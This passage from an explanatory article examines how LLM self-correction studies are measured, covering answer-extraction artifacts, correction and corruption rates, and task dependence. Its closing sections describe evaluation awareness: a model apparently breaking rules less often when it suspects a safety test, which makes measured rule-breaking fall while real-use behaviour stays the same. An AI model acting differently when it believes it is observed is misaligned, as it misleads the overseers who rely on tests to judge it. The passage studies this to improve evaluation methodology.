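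All of these rules rely on accuracy to measure whether the model was right. But a program has to find the answer in the model's text, and it normally marks the answer wrong if it can't find it. Suppose a model works out 160 of 200 answers correctly but runs out of tokens before stating 20 of them. Its recorded accuracy is 70%. If the revision round gives it room to finish and it repeats the same answers, its recorded accuracy rises to 80%, and revision seems to have corrected 20 errors.

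Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how often this happens. They divided the change in accuracy into three parts:

total change = change where both answers were readable + gain from answers that became readable − loss from answers that became unreadable

The researchers tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. In the 12 cases where a meaningful share of answers was unreadable, readability generally affected the score more than changes in the answers did. Repairing the prompts could even make revision look helpful instead of harmful for the same model on the same task. With the original prompts, revisions often ran out of space, and revision looked harmful. With the repaired prompts, most of the remaining unreadable answers were first answers, and revision looked helpful. Where both answers were readable, the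 change was small with either set of prompts.

An answer that becomes readable may also have become right for the first time, so the division does not prove that the model had the answer all along. Chen and colleagues therefore made models state an answer in a fixed format, using the reasoning they had already written. Across 14 cases, this removed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the change where both answers were readable. Part of the gap remained in the two cases with the largest effects, so readability may not fully explain them.

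The odds that a revision changed a readable answer, or made one wrong, were 16 to 21 times higher for the two smallest models than for the larger ones, though this comparison uses only four versions of Qwen3.5. In a small extra test with two far larger models, revision raised recorded accuracy by up to 27.5 points, but the part due to changed answers was zero in all five cases.

A developer may still value a second pass that turns unreadable answers into ones a system can find and use. But that improvement isn't evidence that the model can detect its errors, and a higher token limit on the first attempt might achieve the same result with less compute.

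### What a classification has to report

Researchers noticed long before these schemes that "does self-correction work?" covers several questions. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey with a checklist for such research, found that earlier studies often did not define their research questions in detail. It separates whether a model can correct itself from whether its final answer is better than other methods would produce. A model can do the first without the second, so a classification needs to compare the final answers with an equal-compute baseline as well as with the model's first answers.

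A published label also has to name the kind of depth and describe the procedure, including the exact prompt. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), for example, uses a critic prompt that tells the model not to assume that an answer is right or wrong. The critic may flag an error only if it can identify a specific factual mistake or logical fallacy, and otherwise replies that it found none. Results from that prompt should not share a label with results from a prompt that tells the model to find problems. The label should also state how the marking program extracted answers and how many it could not read.

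Whether self-critique helps may depend more on the task than on the model. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* had GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repair their own programs on four sets of coding problems, in Python and Java, and found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task. A ranking of models that averages over tasks could therefore depend mostly on which tasks it includes.

For each task, readers need the starting accuracy, the rate at which revision corrects wrong answers, and the rate at which it corrupts right ones. Reitich adds that these rates are valid only if the same questions appear before and after revision and the same rule marks both answers. If a model only judges whether an answer is right, its mistakes are false alarms and missed errors, which belong in a separate table from corrections and corruptions.

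Combining those two kinds of mistake in one accuracy figure can also mislead. If a model is right 90% of the time and approves every answer it writes, its judgements are 90% accurate, yet it finds none of its errors. Samanta and colleagues therefore report separately how many wrong answers a model flags and how many right ones it leaves alone. They found that models failed to recognise right answers and changed them to wrong ones over repeated rounds, which an overall accuracy figure had hidden.

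Testing several depths would show whether a gain continues, stops or reverses, and repeated runs would show how much of it was luck. In Zhang's data, Phi-4-reasoning-plus rose from 64.2% to 71.5% on a causal-reasoning test after one revision round without external feedback. It corrected 26.5% of its errors and corrupted 3.4% of its right answers. The model did not benefit from self-correction on grade-school maths, so the gain does not hold for every task. Deciding whether to use revision would also require comparing it with a vote over several fresh answers using the same compute, testing further rounds and repeating the whole test.

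A model may also behave differently in a safety test when it recognises the test. Anthropic included this "evaluation awareness" in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. This awareness could distort a comparison between depths if longer reasoning makes a model more likely to notice that a situation is staged.

Suppose a model breaks a rule 10% of the time when it believes a situation is real and 2% of the time when it suspects a test. With short reasoning it suspects a test in 20% of cases, and with long reasoning in 70%. Its measured rate of rule-breaking then falls from 8.4% to 4.4%, and any of the schemes would record an improvement, although the model is just as likely to break the rule in real use. Even if longer reasoning also doubled rule-breaking in situations the model believed were real, from 10% to 20%, the measured rate would still fall, to 7.4%.

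Researchers can reduce this problem by making staged situations more realistic and by reporting, at each depth, how often the model appears to suspect a test. Counting only how often it mentions a test in its reasoning would miss suspicion that it does not write down. That count could also rise with depth even if suspicion did not, because a model that reasons longer has more room to mention a test.
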